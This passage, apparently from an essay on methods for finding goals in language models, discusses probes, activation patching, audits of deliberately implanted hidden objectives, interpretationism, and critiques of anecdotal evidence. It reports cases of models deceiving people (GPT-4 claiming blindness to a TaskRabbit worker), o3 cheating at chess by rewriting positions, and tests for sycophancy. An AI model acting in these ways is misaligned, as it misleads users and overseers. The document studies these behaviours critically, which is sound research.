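This is the right kind of evidence for such an excuse, but the 58% is hard to interpret. On the decoded map, 82.5% of moves were right, compared with 86.9% on the real grid. An accurate record of what the model believed should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real one, so some of the blur probably comes from the probe rather than the model. Accepting up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal made the decoded maps fit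 better than the real grid, but it also made it easier for any move to count as right. It would be useful to blur the real grid at random by the same amount and count how many wrong moves that would excuse.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the model used the information the probes had decoded. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that each grid had a different correct move, and kept only pairs where the model chose correctly in both. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it when done at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. The move stayed the same, as it should have, in 144 control runs.

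The success with all layers is limited evidence, because copying everything the model has computed about another grid is close to showing it that grid, and copying everything at the last token is close to copying the answer. The experiment therefore did not isolate a state that represents the goal's position and guides the model's moves, whereas the Othello experiment did isolate such a state for tiles. Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread over many layers, and they describe the causal link as an open challenge.

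Even if the researchers had found such a state, it would have shown where the model takes the goal square to be, not that the model is trying to get there. A model told to avoid the square would also need to know where it is. The researchers could run the same grids with an instruction to avoid the square. A state that represents the model's aim should differ between the two sets of runs, and copying it from the avoidance runs into the original runs should make the model avoid the square.

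### An objective that someone put there

Testing how well a method finds goals requires a model whose goal is already known. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare case, in which auditors looked for an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. Their conclusions could be checked against that objective, whereas nobody can check whether Xu and Rivera's classifier gave the correct score for goal-directedness.

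This kind of exercise also offers a way around Chalmers's difficulty, because the implanted objective provides the independent information that a probe for goals needs. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer prepares ten models and implants an objective in five of them. An auditor who knows that there are five and guesses at random has a 1 in 252 chance of identifying all five. It is important to include models without an implanted objective, because otherwise a method that finds a hidden goal in every model would look perfect.

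The known answer is only the objective the trainers meant to instil. As with reward, training a model towards an objective does not guarantee that the model pursues it, so the trainers have to use behavioural tests to confirm that it does. A method that finds implanted objectives may miss goals that arise as a by-product of ordinary training, if models store those goals differently.

### What a chatbot wants

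Some philosophers think we can say what a chatbot wants without finding any particular state inside it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) take this approach in *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide*. *AI Wellbeing* uses the name *interpretationism* for the view that Dennett and Davidson shared. On this view, a chatbot wants to help its users if that desire, together with suitable beliefs, makes the best sense of what it writes and does.

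An interpreter would probably first consider two desires, to help the user and to please the user. These usually lead to the same answer, so she has to find cases where they don't. For example, she could show the chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw, sometimes saying that she wrote it and is proud of it, and sometimes saying that a rival wrote it. If the chatbot praises the plan in the first case and points out the flaw in the second, the desire to please fits its answers better. As with any test of a purposive law, she should predict the result in advance and repeat the test with many plans.

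For some agents, the internal evidence is as easy to get as the behavioural evidence. *AI Wellbeing* discusses *language agents*, programs that store memories as ordinary sentences and use a language model to decide what to do. One of them, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, was given an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpretationist checks whether the agent acts like someone who wants to hold the party. Someone who looks for internal states can point to the sentence stating the goal, which the agent consults when it decides what to pay attention to. A tester can also replace "party" with "book club" in that sentence and see whether the invitations change.

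Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, give a different reason for taking a model's desires seriously. Language models can introduce a new name for a new thing. This is hard to explain if models are like printing presses, which pass on meaning without creating any, but it could be explained if they had beliefs, desires and intentions. This would be a reason to think that a model has some desires, but it would not show which ones.

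Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede argue that attempts to match internal states with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. The 456 attempts that changed nothing on the grid lend their argument some support, because a probe had read the map from one of the same layers. But research that starts from behaviour can still go on to study internal states, as in the opposite-instruction test, which uses a difference in behaviour to decide which internal state to look for.

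### Reading purposes into anecdotes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that researchers can easily see purposes that are not there. They compare studies of whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The anecdote does not show whether she invented a name or signed separately for the water and the bird, and her trainers did not work out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

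The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had simply learned that a burst of signs brings food or tickling sooner. That is a functional explanation of the signing, which does not require the apes to mean anything by it.

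Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Retellings usually omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which couldn't do so itself. In another case, researchers reported that models often cheat at chess. The claim seems justified for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be bad ones.

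Many experiments give a model one goal and then hint at another, and the result can sound alarming if the model wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the first result sounded alarming because of its story. They also compare a model to an actor who is willing to betray friends on stage, which is little evidence of what he wants or how he behaves at home. A tester who attributes a goal to a model therefore has to say whether the model has it in every conversation or only in a role set up by the prompt.

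A single well-documented case shows that a model can do something, which partly supports the reply that anecdotes are good enough if we are worried about the worst case. But one case does not establish a purposive law. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls her opponent's serve out when it was in. To know whether she is cheating or made a mistake, we have to see whether she does it again and, one might add, whether she does it mostly on important points.

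Looking inside a model does not remove the danger, because anyone who searches 34 million units for one with a sinister label will probably find it, especially as the labels for Claude 3 Sonnet's units came partly from Claude itself. The researcher has to say beforehand which state she expects to find and what should happen when she changes it. Internal evidence can then support a claim that behaviour leaves open. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a deceiver must have an accurate representation of the truth as well as give false information. If a probe reads the correct answer from a model's activations while the model writes a wrong one, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. To show that the model was using the correct answer when it chose the wrong one, the researcher would still have to change the state that encodes the correct answer and see whether the model wrote something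 else.
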